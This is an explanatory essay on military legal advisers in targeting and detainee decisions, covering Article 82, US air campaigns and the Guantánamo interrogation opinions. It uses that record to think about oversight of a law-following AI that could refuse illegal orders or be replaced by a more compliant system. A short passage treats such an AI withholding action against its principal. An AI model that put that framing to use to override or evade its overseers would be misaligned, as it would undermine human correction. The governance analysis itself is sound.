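# Military legal advisers in targeting decisions and what their record means for AI oversight

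## What a military legal adviser does and why the role is compared with AI

A military legal adviser is a lawyer who advises a commander on the law governing operations, including what the force may attack, which weapons it may use, and how it must treat the people it captures, but the commander makes the decisions. Most of this law is the law of armed conflict, the treaties and customary rules on how states and armed groups may fight, which many lawyers call international humanitarian law. In the United States the adviser is usually a judge advocate, a uniformed lawyer whom soldiers call a JAG. About 5,000 judge advocates serve on active duty, roughly 0.4 per cent of the force, according to *The Role of the Judge Advocates General and of Judge Advocates* (Baker, Altenburg and colleagues, 2025), a primer by a former military appeals judge and three retired senior military lawyers. Much of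 their work is unrelated to targeting, such as drafting wills, reviewing contracts, and prosecuting and defending at courts-martial.

A planned strike illustrates the part of the legal adviser's job that matters here. Intelligence staff believe that an enemy force stores rockets in a warehouse on the edge of a town. Planners propose to hit it with two large bombs on a weekday afternoon. Two houses and a workshop are close enough for the blast to reach them. The plan goes to the legal adviser before the commander approves the attack.

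The adviser first asks whether the warehouse is a military target. The rule of distinction allows attacks on fighters and military objectives and forbids attacks on civilians and civilian objects. Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949 for international wars, sets two conditions for a military objective. The object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A warehouse is ordinarily civilian. Rockets inside it make it a military objective by use, but if the enemy moved them out last week, it is probably civilian again, so the adviser asks who saw the rockets and when.

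The adviser then considers proportionality, the rule against attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule sets no ratio or permitted number of deaths. Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, and the legal test is what the commander could reasonably expect beforehand, regardless of the actual outcome. For the warehouse, the adviser needs to know roughly how many people will be in the houses and the workshop at that hour, and roughly how many rockets the building holds. Other staff produce those estimates.

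Even if the harm is not excessive, the attacker must take feasible precautions to reduce it. Article 57 of the Protocol requires the attacker to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimise civilian harm, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and call the attack off if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. A good adviser who objects to a strike also suggests alternatives that might reduce the harm, such as using one smaller bomb or waiting until night, when the workshop is empty (though the houses are then full).

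Last, the adviser checks the rules of engagement, a military's own orders on when and how it may use force. These may be stricter than the law, so a lawful attack can still break them. For instance, they might require a higher headquarters to approve any strike expected to kill more than a set number of civilians. Baker and colleagues say the judge advocate's job includes telling the commander which objections are based on law and which on policy or prudence.

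The United States has never ratified the Protocol, but it accepts the core of these rules as customary law. The Department of Defense *Law of War Manual* (2015) bases the principles of distinction and proportionality on three more fundamental ones: military necessity, humanity and honor.

The warehouse is a case of deliberate targeting, in which the staff plan an attack in advance and usually have days or weeks to review it. The adviser can send the file back and ask for a more recent photograph. In dynamic targeting, targets arise during operations and the review takes hours or minutes. General Philip Breedlove, a former NATO commander whom Baker and colleagues quote, describes a commander turning in mid-operation to look at the JAG, who then gives an opinion that "either enables the commander, or suggests caution". The legal questions are the same as for the warehouse, but the adviser has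 to answer them with the information already available.

### Where the duty to have a lawyer comes from

The Geneva Conventions of 1949 required states to teach the Conventions to their troops, but did not require commanders to have lawyers. The Hague Convention of 1907 had already required states to issue instructions in line with the laws of war. In *The Status of the Legal Advisor to the Armed Forces* (1983), the Israeli brigadier general Shefi reads these treaties as implicitly recognizing that armies need legal advice.

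An express duty to provide legal advisers came out of expert talks convened from 1971 to 1973 by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes and helps to develop the law of armed conflict. *Role of legal advisers in armed forces* (Draper, 1978) credits the Canadian experts with the provision and calls it bold. The ICRC wanted it as a remedy for ignorance of the law. One of its lawyers told the later diplomatic conference that many violations arose because people did not know the rules, and that commanders with a lawyer beside them would apply the rules better. *Organization for Battle* (Norsworthy, 1981) reproduces the statement. A lawyer who supplies missing knowledge helps a commander who wants to obey the law but is unsure what it requires. It is much less obvious what the lawyer does for a commander who knows the law and wants to go ahead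 anyway.

The early drafts were stronger than the version states finally accepted. Elliott, in *Book Reviews* (1983), summarises the negotiating history from a commentary by three delegates, Michael Bothe, Karl Josef Partsch and Waldemar Solf. The first Red Cross proposal would have fixed the lawyer's place in the military hierarchy and spelled out supervisory functions over military instructions and breaches of the law. Brazil led the opposition, arguing that the proposal was too ambitious for many states. Several states insisted that advisers should "assist and not control".

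The text had already been cut back by October 1973. Under Article 71 of the ICRC's *Draft Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions of August 12, 1949* (1973), states "shall employ" in their armed forces "qualified legal advisers", who "shall advise" commanders and "shall ensure" that the troops receive appropriate instruction. The governments' conference, which sat from 1974 to 1977 (Sandoz, Swinarski and Zimmermann, *Commentary on the Additional Protocols of 8 June 1977*, 1987), softened the text further. The Swiss Federal Political Department's *Official Records of the Diplomatic Conference* (1978) shows that a sub-group quickly agreed on new wording and a working group approved it on 7 April 1975. That wording became Article 82 with small changes.

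### Article 82, phrase by phrase

Article 82 requires states to keep legal advisers "available, when necessary", to advise commanders "at the appropriate level" on how to apply the Conventions and the Protocol and on what instruction to give the armed forces about them.

States have this duty "at all times", including peacetime. Other parties to a conflict, meaning national liberation movements, have it only during the conflict.

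Article 82 requires only that states have legal advisers "available", so a commander who never consults them has not, on the face of the text, broken it. The 1973 draft went further and required the advisers to give advice. Yoram Dinstein, an Israeli scholar of the laws of war, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Advisers in the Field during Armed Conflict* (2021) that advisers must be ready to warn commanders on their own initiative, and so need access to them and enough rank to use it. This is a sensible account of what the job requires, but the treaty guarantees neither the rank nor the access.

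The article does not say who decides when legal advice is "necessary". In a headquarters it will normally be the commander or the staff, whose plan the lawyer would examine. The ICRC's *Legal Advisers in Armed Forces* (2021) says the flexible wording does not release a state from creating the post, but accepts a very wide range of practice, from states with advisers at nearly every level of command to states that call on them only in exceptional situations.

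The phrase "at the appropriate level" also lets each state choose where to post its advisers. Armies used to consider a division or larger formation the right place for a lawyer. Dinstein reports a growing tendency to post them to brigades, and even to smaller formations that act independently, while in air and naval campaigns they usually sit at the central command. E-mail has made their physical location less important. The Winograd Commission, which investigated Israel's 2006 war with Hezbollah, concluded that commanders in battle should concentrate on fighting and not spend critical time consulting lawyers. Dinstein replies that the lawyers are attached to large headquarters, where staff discussions are constant anyway, and that commanders themselves often start the conversation because they would rather pause briefly than face a long prosecution later. His reply is convincing for a fixed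 target like the warehouse, but less so for a target that will drive away in five minutes.

The ICRC's *Legal advisers in armed forces* (2003) describes the two subjects of advice as complementary, because troops who learned the rules in peacetime will bring the adviser fewer bad plans in wartime. On instruction, too, the final text gave the adviser a smaller role than the draft. The 1973 draft had the adviser ensure that instruction took place, while Article 82 has the adviser tell the commander what instruction would be appropriate and leaves the commander to arrange it.

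Acceptance of Article 82 has spread well beyond the states that ratified the Protocol. The ICRC lists the duty as Rule 141 in its study of customary law. On that view, it binds every state, even those outside the treaty, and applies in civil wars too. The rule does not require armed groups to have lawyers, but they cannot use the lack of one to excuse a violation. The United States signed the Protocol in December 1977 and objects to much of it, but not to Article 82. Dinstein notes that the Pentagon's law of war manual confirms this. In 1981 Norsworthy, a US Army lawyer, recommended that the armed forces set aside people and money for the article in case the United States ratified the Protocol. It never did, but judge advocates now serve at almost every level of command.

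### What the article leaves open

Article 82 does not give the adviser a veto. The ICRC states that advisers do not replace commanders, who keep both the leading role and the responsibility. American officers say "JAGs advise; commanders decide", which Baker and colleagues qualify by adding that the commander decides among lawfully available options. The commander therefore has no right to choose an unlawful option, even though the lawyer cannot stop it. Dinstein names one exception, Israel, where lawyers can in practice block a commander.

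The article also does not oblige the commander to follow the advice or to explain a decision to ignore it. An unlawful attack is still unlawful under other law, and the commander can be tried for it, though lawyers disagree about how far mistaken advice excuses a commander who relied on it. Elliott noticed the gap in 1983. In their commentary, the delegates ask who is responsible when a commander disregards the adviser and who is responsible when the adviser is wrong, but they answer neither question.

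The article does not require advisers to be independent either, and the word "qualified" was in the draft but is not in the treaty. The ICRC argues that competence is implied, since nobody can advise effectively without it. Some states protect advisers' independence in domestic law. A US statute forbids any officer or employee of the Defense Department to interfere with the independent legal advice that the Navy's top lawyer, the Judge Advocate General, gives to the Secretary of the Navy and the Chief of Naval Operations. Parallel provisions cover the other services, and Baker and colleagues treat the same independence as a duty of judge advocates who advise commanders in the field. These provisions protect the advice but may not protect the adviser's job, since a superior who is barred from interfering with one opinion may still be able to choose a different lawyer to write the next.

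Under Article 82, a commander can consult a lawyer informally, and nobody has to record the question, the facts or the answer. The ICRC suggests that wartime advisers check whether subordinate units are following the consultation procedure, which is sensible but only possible where a procedure exists. Without a record, an investigator who arrives a year later has to rely on the memories of the participants, who have an incentive to remember the consultation in their own favour.

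### Whom the adviser answers to

A state must also decide who commands the adviser, and the ICRC describes two arrangements. In the first, the adviser serves only under the officer in charge of the unit or headquarters. In the second, the adviser also serves under the defence ministry's legal department. The ICRC's 2003 factsheet says that both command the adviser in this second arrangement, while its 2021 factsheet says that the officer has direct command and the department gives overall direction. Neither factsheet recommends one arrangement over the other.

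The adviser's reporting line matters when the adviser and the commander disagree. An adviser who answers only to the commander may depend on that commander for the next appraisal and perhaps the next posting, and has nowhere obvious to take an objection. The advantage of this arrangement is that it encourages trust. Breedlove said that building a relationship of complete confidence with his JAG was among the first things he did in any new command, and a commander will more readily show an unfinished plan to a member of his own staff than to somebody who reports to the capital. A second reporting line to a legal department gives the adviser colleagues to consult and a senior lawyer who can back an unwelcome opinion. This helps the adviser resist pressure from the commander, but it may also transmit pressure that starts in the ministry.

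The American system borrows from both. A command's senior lawyer, the staff judge advocate, belongs to the commander's staff. The Judge Advocates General recruit and train the lawyers but are in a separate administrative chain, and according to Baker and colleagues they do not give operational advice to commanders in the field. Dinstein asks only that uniformed advisers be "somewhat detached" from the straight chain of command, and the general law is hardly more specific.

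### The comparison with AI

Some writers on AI have proposed a law-following AI, which would serve its principal (the person or institution whose instructions it carries out) but refuse to follow illegal orders or use illegal means. In an army or a ministry, such a system would serve the institution's authorised command within legal limits that the command cannot waive. Military legal advisers also serve a command within legal limits, and armed forces have relied on them for decades, including in wartime. Their record can be examined for evidence of how such limits hold up under pressure, including commanders' ambition and lawyers' fatigue.

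The comparison is loose in one important respect. A legal adviser only gives advice, so a commander who ignores it can still go ahead with the strike. A layered AI would withhold its own action, which makes it more like a soldier who refuses an order, and it would have something like the control that states declined to give lawyers in the 1970s. States were also wary of letting soldiers refuse orders. The ICRC's 1973 draft included an article protecting anyone who disobeyed an order to commit a grave breach. The ICRC kept the article that narrow because experts worried about discipline if soldiers could decide at any moment whether to obey. The final treaty has no such article. In other respects, the AI may well be in the same position as the lawyer. It too would judge a target on facts that other people supply, and somebody would have the authority to switch it off or replace it with a more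 compliant system.

How much the human arrangement restrains anyone therefore depends on details that Article 82 leaves to each state and each headquarters. Five questions bring those details out, and they apply to every case, whether the adviser won the argument, lost it or never heard about it:

1. Did the commander consult the adviser in time, while the plan could still change?
2. What facts did the adviser have, and who supplied them?
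3. What was the advice? ("Lawful", "lawful but unwise" and "lawful if the houses are empty" are different answers, and people later tend to remember only the first word.)
4. Who could override the adviser, turn to another lawyer, or replace the adviser altogether?
5. What followed, for the people the decision affected, for the commander and for the adviser?

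## Legal review of United States air strikes, 1991 to 2021

States adopted Article 82 in 1977, but American lawyers did not routinely check air targets until the Gulf War of 1991. Craig Jones, a political geographer at Newcastle University, traces the change in *Legal Advice in Modern Aerial Warfare*, a 2021 essay published by the Lieber Institute. During the Second World War, the US Army classed its lawyers with the supply services. One lawyer, Colonel Howard Brundage, remembered being "far down the line from the man who pulled the trigger". In Vietnam, officers chose air targets in control rooms and literally locked lawyers out.

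In 1968 American soldiers killed more than 300 civilians in the Vietnamese village of My Lai. An Army investigation concluded that poor training in the laws of war was one cause. The Defense Department then set up a Law of War Program, which required each service to organise itself so that its troops followed the law. *Operations Law and Rules of Engagement* (1992), an article in the Air Force's *Airpower Journal*, dates the first version of the program's directive to 1974. Jones credits the program with involving lawyers in drafting rules of engagement as well as in teaching.

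Military lawyers also developed operational law, which covers whatever law a commander needs in planning and running an operation, including rules of engagement and the choice of targets. Its early advocates presented the law as a way to help win wars, in answer to a common complaint among Vietnam veterans that legal restrictions had helped to lose theirs. Before attacking an urban area in Vietnam, aircrews often had to warn the inhabitants and give them time to leave, even while taking fire from it. They could bomb a surface-to-air missile site only after it had fired at them. The lawyers pointed out that politicians had imposed many of these limits and that the law did not require them. According to Jones, legal advisers in the following decades told commanders that actions the commanders had assumed were illegal were allowed.

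Military lawyers joined targeting decisions with two jobs, to prevent another My Lai and to remove restrictions that the law did not impose. One person can do both, but a lawyer who is unsure about a target has to decide whether to worry more about approving an unlawful strike or blocking a lawful one.

### The air war of 1991

A coalition led by the United States bombed Iraq for 43 days, starting on 17 January 1991, to drive the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. Judge advocates deployed with the headquarters of Central Command, which ran the war, and with its air component and individual air wings. Some worked in the "Black Hole", the nickname for a basement storeroom in the Saudi air force headquarters where a special staff planned the air campaign. The General Counsel's office of the Department of Defense also advised on the law of war and the rules of engagement, according to the department's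 report to Congress on the war.

Early on, Colonel Dennis Kansala, the air component's senior lawyer, and his staff cut the draft rules of engagement from 18 pages to four. The final rules also omitted a sentence that American forces had long included in such documents, urging crews to minimise the risk of civilian casualties. Major Harry Heintzelman, one of the lawyers in the Black Hole, said afterwards that the omission was deliberate. *Operations Law and Rules of Engagement* praises it because the sentence had misled crews into thinking that a lawful air campaign must avoid civilian deaths altogether. The law does not require that, but it does require attackers to take feasible precautions, so the sentence was a fair summary of one part of the law. The rules still required crews who could not find or identify their targets to bring their bombs home, and about a quarter of combat missions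 ended with weapons unreleased.

### A deliberate strike: the Al Firdos bunker

The article also describes how planned targets were ordinarily reviewed, and it discusses a strike that went badly wrong, on the Al Firdos bunker in Baghdad. Intelligence staff had identified the bunker as a military command post and added it to the target list. Ordinarily, targeting officers confirmed the intelligence, checked how close the target was to places where they knew civilians to be, and estimated the danger to those civilians. They then nominated the target to a board that included a judge advocate. This lawyer saw other people's claims about what the building was for and their estimates of who was near it. Lieutenant General Charles Horner, the air commander, reviewed the board's approved targets again with one of his own legal advisers.

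Planners next chose the aircraft, the bombs and the amount of damage they wanted, and again considered nearby civilians. Guided weapons made up less than 9 per cent of the tonnage that American aircraft dropped in the war, so for most targets the planners could control only roughly where the bombs would land. The plan went into the air tasking order, a daily document that set out targets, times and weapons for between 2,000 and 3,000 flights. Planning a strike took from a few hours to five days. Once the order went out to the flying units, crews in the air applied the rules of engagement on their own judgement.

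Aircraft hit Al Firdos on 13 February 1991. Civilians had been using a floor above the command post as a shelter during night raids, and about 300 of them died. Senior officers said that the planners had not known they were there. If so, the strike probably met the legal test, which excludes hindsight. The article goes further and holds Iraq wholly responsible, because it had turned an air-raid shelter into a command post and let civilians in. Given that history, an obvious question for a target board was whether families still slept in the building. A lawyer could have asked this but would have depended on the intelligence staff for the answer.

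Lewis (2003), in *The law of aerial bombardment in the 1991 Gulf War*, concludes that the campaign had appropriate legal oversight, but that even appropriate oversight cannot prevent civilian suffering. The Al Firdos strike fits that conclusion, since several days of review are of little use when nobody in the process knows the relevant fact. After the strike, General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave himself a role in approving targets in Baghdad. This added a more senior approver, but he still depended on the same intelligence.

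David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who was the campaign's principal attack planner, describes Powell's intervention in his speech *Airpower, Law and the Warfighter's Perspective* (2023). He also says that he met only one legal refusal during the campaign. The planners wanted to bring down a statue of Saddam Hussein in Baghdad and a pair of giant crossed swords on a parade route, to show Iraqis that he had lost control. A judge advocate at Tactical Air Command objected that these were historical monuments. Deptula had not known that this lawyer received the plan.

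Brigadier General Buster Glosson, who led the planning, gave a different account in a 1991 interview. He said that the monuments had never been on the target lists, and that his own judge advocates had told him the law protected them as cultural objects. The two men worked on the same air plan, but they disagree about which lawyers objected and whether the monuments were ever targets. In both accounts the planners left the monuments alone, which did little to hinder the campaign.

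### A dynamic strike: Mullah Omar, October 2001

Deptula directed air operations again on 7 October 2001, the first night of the American war in Afghanistan. He says a Predator drone followed Mullah Omar, the Taliban leader, from his compound in Kandahar to an adobe building about 13 kilometres away, where the movement's senior figures were meeting. Two fighters with 1,000-pound bombs were waiting 20 miles to the south. In 1991 Deptula had built the attack plans under general guidance from his commander, with a judge advocate in the planning cell. This time General Tommy Franks, the head of Central Command, had to decide, so the request went up to him and his legal adviser while the aircraft waited.

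The adviser had no target board to support her and did not have days to request another photograph. She told Franks that one of the neighbouring huts was inside the circle drawn around the aim point to show where the bomb might harm people or property besides the target. Franks never gave his approval. Another government agency, which controlled the drone, fired a missile at an empty truck outside the building, hoping to frighten Omar into the open. The plan failed, and the Americans never found Omar, who reportedly died in 2013.

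In Deptula's account, the lawyer supplied a fact and left the weighing to the commander. He says she did what she was supposed to do, and he blames Franks for caring too much about one hut. He also repeats a rumour that Franks was thinking of the mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade two years earlier. The proportionality rule might well have allowed the strike if it was likely to kill the Taliban's leadership. Deptula is certain that Omar was inside, although he also says the drone's camera could not distinguish one individual from another. Franks held his fire after the lawyer gave her advice, but he may have done so out of his own caution rather than because of the law.

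Lawyers can also influence a fast strike months before it happens, by helping to write the rules for it. In 1998 and 1999 Deptula commanded the force that patrolled the no-fly zone over northern Iraq, where the rules required him to approve every use of weapons personally. He and his judge advocate rewrote them so that the mission commander in the air could decide, and so that after a hostile act by one Iraqi site the force could attack any part of the country's air defence network. By the spring of 1999, he says, the Iraqis had no working surface-to-air missiles left in the north. Deptula calls the judge advocate's work on the rules critical. That work was also the main legal check on the strikes, because crews no longer had to call headquarters first.

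### Al Udeid and the Baghdad paddles

In the two decades after 2001, the United States ran much of its air war over Iraq, Afghanistan and other countries from the Combined Air Operations Center at Al Udeid air base in Qatar. American lawyers worked there around the clock with lawyers from other NATO states. One legal adviser told Jones that he had given advice on well over 1,000 targeting operations in Afghanistan alone. The lawyers found deliberate (planned) targeting so repetitive that they compared it to Groundhog Day. They described themselves as "fact happy" about planned targets, meaning they trusted the intelligence, but they often admitted serious gaps in what they knew about dynamic ones.

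A dynamic target could also appear while the lawyer was in the shower or on the far side of the base. The command at Al Udeid therefore moved the lawyers' quarters closer to the operations floor, so that even a sleeping lawyer was only a few minutes away. This is decent evidence that commanders there wanted the advice, since they probably would not have moved the quarters if legal review were only a formality.

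A special operations task force in Baghdad had a faster method. Its commander cleared many thousands of strikes against the Islamic State, the armed group that had seized large parts of Iraq and Syria. Everyone whose approval he needed, including judge advocates and the controllers who guide aircraft onto targets, had a table-tennis paddle that was green on one side and red on the other. When all the paddles showed green, the commander authorised the strike. An official who worked there told Jones that the process sometimes took seconds.

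The paddles ensured that somebody consulted the lawyer before the strike, which Article 82 does not do, and everyone could see a red one. But they allowed only two answers. A lawyer who thought that a strike was lawful if the houses were empty, or lawful but unwise, had to pick a colour anyway or speak up and delay the strike. A few seconds is also too short to examine evidence. In that time, a lawyer can at most check that what the analysts report (or, in more recent wars, what software reports) meets the criteria in the rules.

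Jones estimates that about 85 per cent of targets have been dynamic since the campaign against the Islamic State began in 2014, though he warns that the American data are hard to separate into deliberate and dynamic strikes. If he is roughly right, about one target in seven could have had the days of review available in 1991. His doctoral dissertation, *The war lawyers*, describes the lawyers' part in time-sensitive targeting as "extremely limited and sometimes non-existent". But the Baghdad lawyers evidently had some part in thousands of such strikes, so practice must have varied a good deal between headquarters. Lawyers tended to have the least opportunity to speak when troops on the ground called for a strike in self-defence.

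Human Rights Watch, a campaign group, found that time-sensitive strikes tend to cause more civilian casualties than planned ones. Less thorough legal review is one possible reason, but these strikes also rely on less intelligence, and troops under fire have fewer alternatives. On 29 August 2021, in the last days of the war in Afghanistan, an American drone strike aimed at a supposed member of the Islamic State killed ten civilians. The military first defended it as a "righteous strike", but the Pentagon later called it a tragic mistake.

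Some of the restraint in these campaigns had little to do with lawyers' objections. By Deptula's account, Central Command at first applied a standard of zero civilian casualties against the Islamic State, at the White House's direction. The coalition left the group's oil trucks alone for nearly fifteen months, because the drivers might have been just trying to earn a living. Before it attacked the trucks, aircraft dropped leaflets warning the drivers to get out. Deptula considers the drivers lawful targets. That is debatable, since civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, but he is right that the standard was stricter than proportionality requires. Under a rule of zero expected casualties, a lawyer rarely has to judge how much civilian harm would be excessive.

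### What commanders want from their lawyers

Jones spent much of a decade on his research and interviewed more than 60 legal advisers, commanders and others with targeting experience in the American and Israeli armed forces. The lawyers formally only advise, but those he interviewed in both countries said commanders often ask them yes-or-no questions, such as "can we go ahead?", and treat the answer as permission. One lawyer said his advice seemed to have an "almost divine power" to make commanders hesitate. A senior Air Force lawyer felt "more like a chaplain than a lawyer" because commanders came to him for moral absolution as well as legal advice.

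Article 82 never gave lawyers this kind of influence, and their influence may not make anyone more careful. Legal approval means only that a strike breaks no rule, but a commander who treats it as absolution may stop asking whether the strike is worth carrying out. The lawyer may feel responsible for a decision that formally belongs to someone else. In another 2021 essay, for the Independent Social Research Foundation, Jones quotes a lawyer who saw himself as "the sole remaining impediment to a sentence of death". He also mentions emerging accounts of military lawyers with post-traumatic stress disorder.

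His dissertation concludes that lawyers use the laws of war to reduce violence and also to enable, legitimise and sometimes extend it. The rules for operations over northern Iraq that Deptula rewrote with his judge advocate are an example of enabling. Telling a commander what the law permits is half of a legal adviser's job, so this is not a scandal in itself. But it makes the number of lawyers in a headquarters a poor measure of how much restraint they exercise.

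Commanders sometimes ignore clear legal advice against a strike. Jones reports that a commander in Afghanistan wanted to strike a convoy. His legal adviser told him the strike should not go ahead, because nobody had positively identified the vehicles as a military target and children were present. The adviser says he made this "crystal clear". The commander disregarded him, and the vehicles turned out to be carrying civilians who had no part in the fighting.

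In the convoy case, the adviser knew the facts that mattered and advised against the strike beforehand, but the commander had the power to go ahead and did. Earlier consultation or better intelligence would have made the adviser more certain, but he was already certain enough to say no. Franks, by contrast, held his fire after hearing about a single hut, although his lawyer had apparently not told him that the attack would be illegal. In these two cases, the commander's inclination seems to have mattered more than how strongly the lawyer put the advice. The convoy account comes from the lawyer, however, and a commander whose strike had hit civilians might remember the advice as less clear.

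### Dickinson's conditions and the limits of interviews

For *Military Lawyers on the Battlefield* (2010), the American law professor Laura Dickinson interviewed US judge advocates who had served in Iraq and Afghanistan. Drawing on theories of organisations, she identified four conditions that make soldiers more likely to follow the law. Military lawyers should work alongside the people who run operations, understand the rules and be committed to them, belong to a hierarchy separate from the commanders they advise, and be able to bring about rewards for compliance or penalties for violations. Judge advocates can plausibly meet the last condition because their corps also prosecutes at courts-martial.

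These conditions help explain several of the cases. Lawyers in Vietnam lacked the first. The lawyer in the convoy case had met the commander face to face, or at least had his attention, but would have needed the fourth, a penalty that the commander feared at the time. However, Dickinson's interviewees all worked within one national system that has all four features to some degree, so their accounts are not enough to establish which feature matters or whether three would work as well as four.

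Neither study can establish how many strikes lawyers stopped or changed. When a planner switches to a smaller bomb after talking to a lawyer, the lawyer may believe the advice caused the switch even if the planner had already intended to make it. People who agree to an interview may also differ from those who decline. Memory is another problem. Deptula and Glosson, for example, disagreed about a statue. Outside researchers can seldom settle such disagreements because the files on individual strikes are usually secret.

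Interviews with the military also leave out what happened on the ground. Jones tried to correct for this by talking to people who had lost relatives in air strikes. One was Basim Razzo, whose wife, daughter, brother and nephew died in 2015 when the coalition bombed two family homes in Mosul. The US military had mistaken the houses for an Islamic State compound that produced car bombs. A lawyer who reviewed a target described that way could honestly remember the decision as sound, and an interviewer who spoke only to that lawyer would have no reason to doubt it.

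### The pressure to reach "yes"

Some of the most serious doubts about the arrangement concern the adviser's career. American officers are promoted largely on the basis of written evaluations, and a command's senior lawyer is usually evaluated by the commander or another senior officer in the same headquarters. This can matter even if nobody threatens the lawyer. Many of Jones's interviewees stressed the importance of "fitting-in" with commanders and their staff. Jones reports in his other essay that lawyers who give unwelcome advice are often told to "stay in their lane", and one lawyer told him that advice should "maximise the space for the commander to make a decision".

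Professional pride encourages the same attitude. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will TJAG Firings Diminish the Import of Military Legal Advice?*, several former judge advocates described themselves as "force multipliers" and denied being impediments. (TJAG stands for The Judge Advocate General, a service's top lawyer.) They have a point, since a force that avoids needless killing may well fight better. But lawyers who think of themselves mainly as enablers will find it harder to see saying no as part of doing their job well.

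A commander or planner can go beyond writing a lukewarm evaluation and have a lawyer removed. Jones reports that one of the leading Air Force planners of the 1991 war, whom the essay does not name, had a lawyer removed from the targeting cell over a "clash of personalities". That explanation may be true, but a planner might also give it after removing a lawyer who objected too often. The other lawyers in the building could not be sure which had happened.

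This kind of pressure is more likely to affect advice on doubtful targets, where a lawyer can find one respectable argument for "yes" and stop looking, than to make a lawyer call a massacre lawful, which few would do. Michael Karnavas, a defence lawyer who reviewed Jones's book, suggests that physical distance adds a further risk, because lawyers far from the destruction can more comfortably give the client the advice the client wants.

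Defenders of the arrangement reply that lawyers must work closely with commanders to be heard at all. In Vietnam, commanders could not pressure a lawyer outside a locked door, but they did not have to listen to one either. Jones's interviewees said that their involvement depended partly on their own initiative. They introduced themselves to the specialists in the targeting process, asked for more intelligence and got into meetings uninvited. A lawyer who is present while a plan is still rough can suggest a different hour or a smaller bomb, and so avoid having to reject the final plan.

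This reply makes the number of refusals very hard to interpret. Deptula's single "no", in a campaign of about 120,000 flights, would be expected whether the lawyers had corrected the plans early or had learned not to object. To tell which had happened, an investigator would want a second lawyer, with no stake in the planners' goodwill, to read the same plans. If Deptula's memory is right, something like this happened once by accident, when the one objection came from a lawyer he had not known was reading the plan. That target was of little importance, so the episode is weak evidence of how the planners would have treated an objection to one they badly wanted.

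Dickinson's first and third conditions suggest a compromise in which the lawyer works beside the commander but depends on someone else for career advancement. American practice partly follows this model, since the lawyers belong to a separate corps, but the officers they advise still have a say in their evaluations and, as in 1991, in whether they stay in the room.

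## Guantánamo interrogation rules, 2002 to 2003

Military lawyers also advise on the treatment of prisoners, where there is usually time to consult more than one. In October 2002 the commander of the American prison camp at Guantánamo Bay, Cuba, asked for permission to question detainees more harshly. All four military services commented in writing, and three warned that parts of the request might be criminal. In December, Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld approved most of it anyway. He withdrew the approval six weeks later, and a working group then drafted new rules in early 2003 under a legal opinion that many of its members thought wrong.

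The fullest account is the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into the Treatment of Detainees in U.S. Custody* (2008), which draws on more than 200,000 pages of documents and over 70 interviews. It is not neutral, and the committee's chairman, Senator Carl Levin, presented it in *Treatment of Detainees in U.S. Custody* (2009) as a condemnation of the Bush administration's policies and of senior officials who had tried to blame low-ranking soldiers. But the inquiry quotes the memoranda and e-mails of the time at length, along with the denials of the officials it criticises.

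In February 2002 President George W. Bush decided that the Third Geneva Convention, which protects prisoners of war, did not apply to the conflict with al Qaeda, but he ordered the armed forces to treat detainees humanely as a matter of policy. By October, interrogators at Guantánamo had made little progress with Mohammed al Khatani, whom they suspected of being the intended twentieth hijacker of September 11. On 11 October Lieutenant Colonel Jerald Phifer, the camp's intelligence director, proposed three categories of interrogation techniques. Many resembled techniques used in the military's survival schools, which prepare American troops for capture by an enemy that ignores the Geneva Conventions.

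- Category I: yelling at the detainee and deceiving him, for example about the interrogator's nationality.
- Category II: stress positions, isolation, hooding, removal of clothing, 20-hour interrogations, deprivation of light and sound, and the use of phobias such as fear of dogs.
- Category III: making the detainee believe that death or severe pain was imminent for him or his family, exposure to cold weather or water, a wet towel and dripping water to make him feel that he was suffocating, and grabbing, poking or light pushing.

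### Beaver's opinion

Lieutenant Colonel Diane Beaver, the camp's staff judge advocate, wrote the legal brief that accompanied the request. She told the committee that she and her staff drafted it over the Columbus Day weekend, although it is dated the Friday before.

Beaver started from the position that the Geneva Conventions did not protect the detainees. The Army's interrogation manual followed the Conventions, so she concluded that the manual did not bind interrogators either. Both would normally have limited what interrogators could do. She still had to address the international Convention Against Torture, the federal statute against torture, and the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law that governs American troops.

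The Convention forbids cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment as well as torture. Beaver read the American obligation as covering only acts that the Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution already prohibits as cruel and unusual punishment. Under the test she took from that amendment, force was acceptable if somebody could plausibly have thought it necessary for a legitimate government objective and the interrogator applied it in good faith, not "maliciously or sadistically". This test depends mostly on motive. An interrogator trying to prevent another attack has a legitimate objective almost by definition, so the test would rarely prohibit his use of force, however severe.

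Beaver reasoned that the techniques were lawful under the torture statute so long as interrogators did not specifically intend to cause severe physical pain or prolonged mental harm. She assumed that nobody would inflict severe pain, and she noted that there was no evidence that the techniques caused lasting mental harm, though she later said she had not researched the point. Nine days before her opinion, the camp's behavioural science team had warned that physical or emotional harm might emerge months or years afterwards. Phifer had taken much of his list of techniques from the memo containing this warning.

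Beaver had the most difficulty with the military code. She found that some of the techniques would in themselves be assault and that others might violate the article against threats. A lawyer who reached those conclusions would ordinarily advise against the plan, but Beaver suggested that interrogators obtain "permission or immunity in advance" from the convening authority, the officer who decides whether to send a case to court-martial. The Marine Corps replied in November that it knew of no authority to permit a crime in advance. Instructors at the Army's school for judge advocates later wrote that the proposal had no basis in law.

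Beaver recommended approval, on condition that interrogators receive training and that legal, medical and other staff review each use of the two harsher categories. Her cover memo said that the proposed strategies did not violate applicable federal law. This contradicted her own brief, which had identified a crime under the military code, a federal statute. Major General Michael Dunlavey, the camp's commander, then relied on her analysis when he told his superiors that the techniques did not violate American or international law. Anyone who read only the top pages would have missed the brief's finding.

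Beaver says she knew she needed help. She sent a draft to the senior lawyer at Southern Command, the headquarters above Guantánamo, and received no comments. She also recalls asking Captain Jane Dalton, legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, for help, but Dalton does not remember the conversation. Beaver testified that she had fully expected experts at the highest levels to review her work and was "shocked" when the Defense Department relied on it. She concluded that other lawyers had avoided writing anything so that nobody could link them to the decision.

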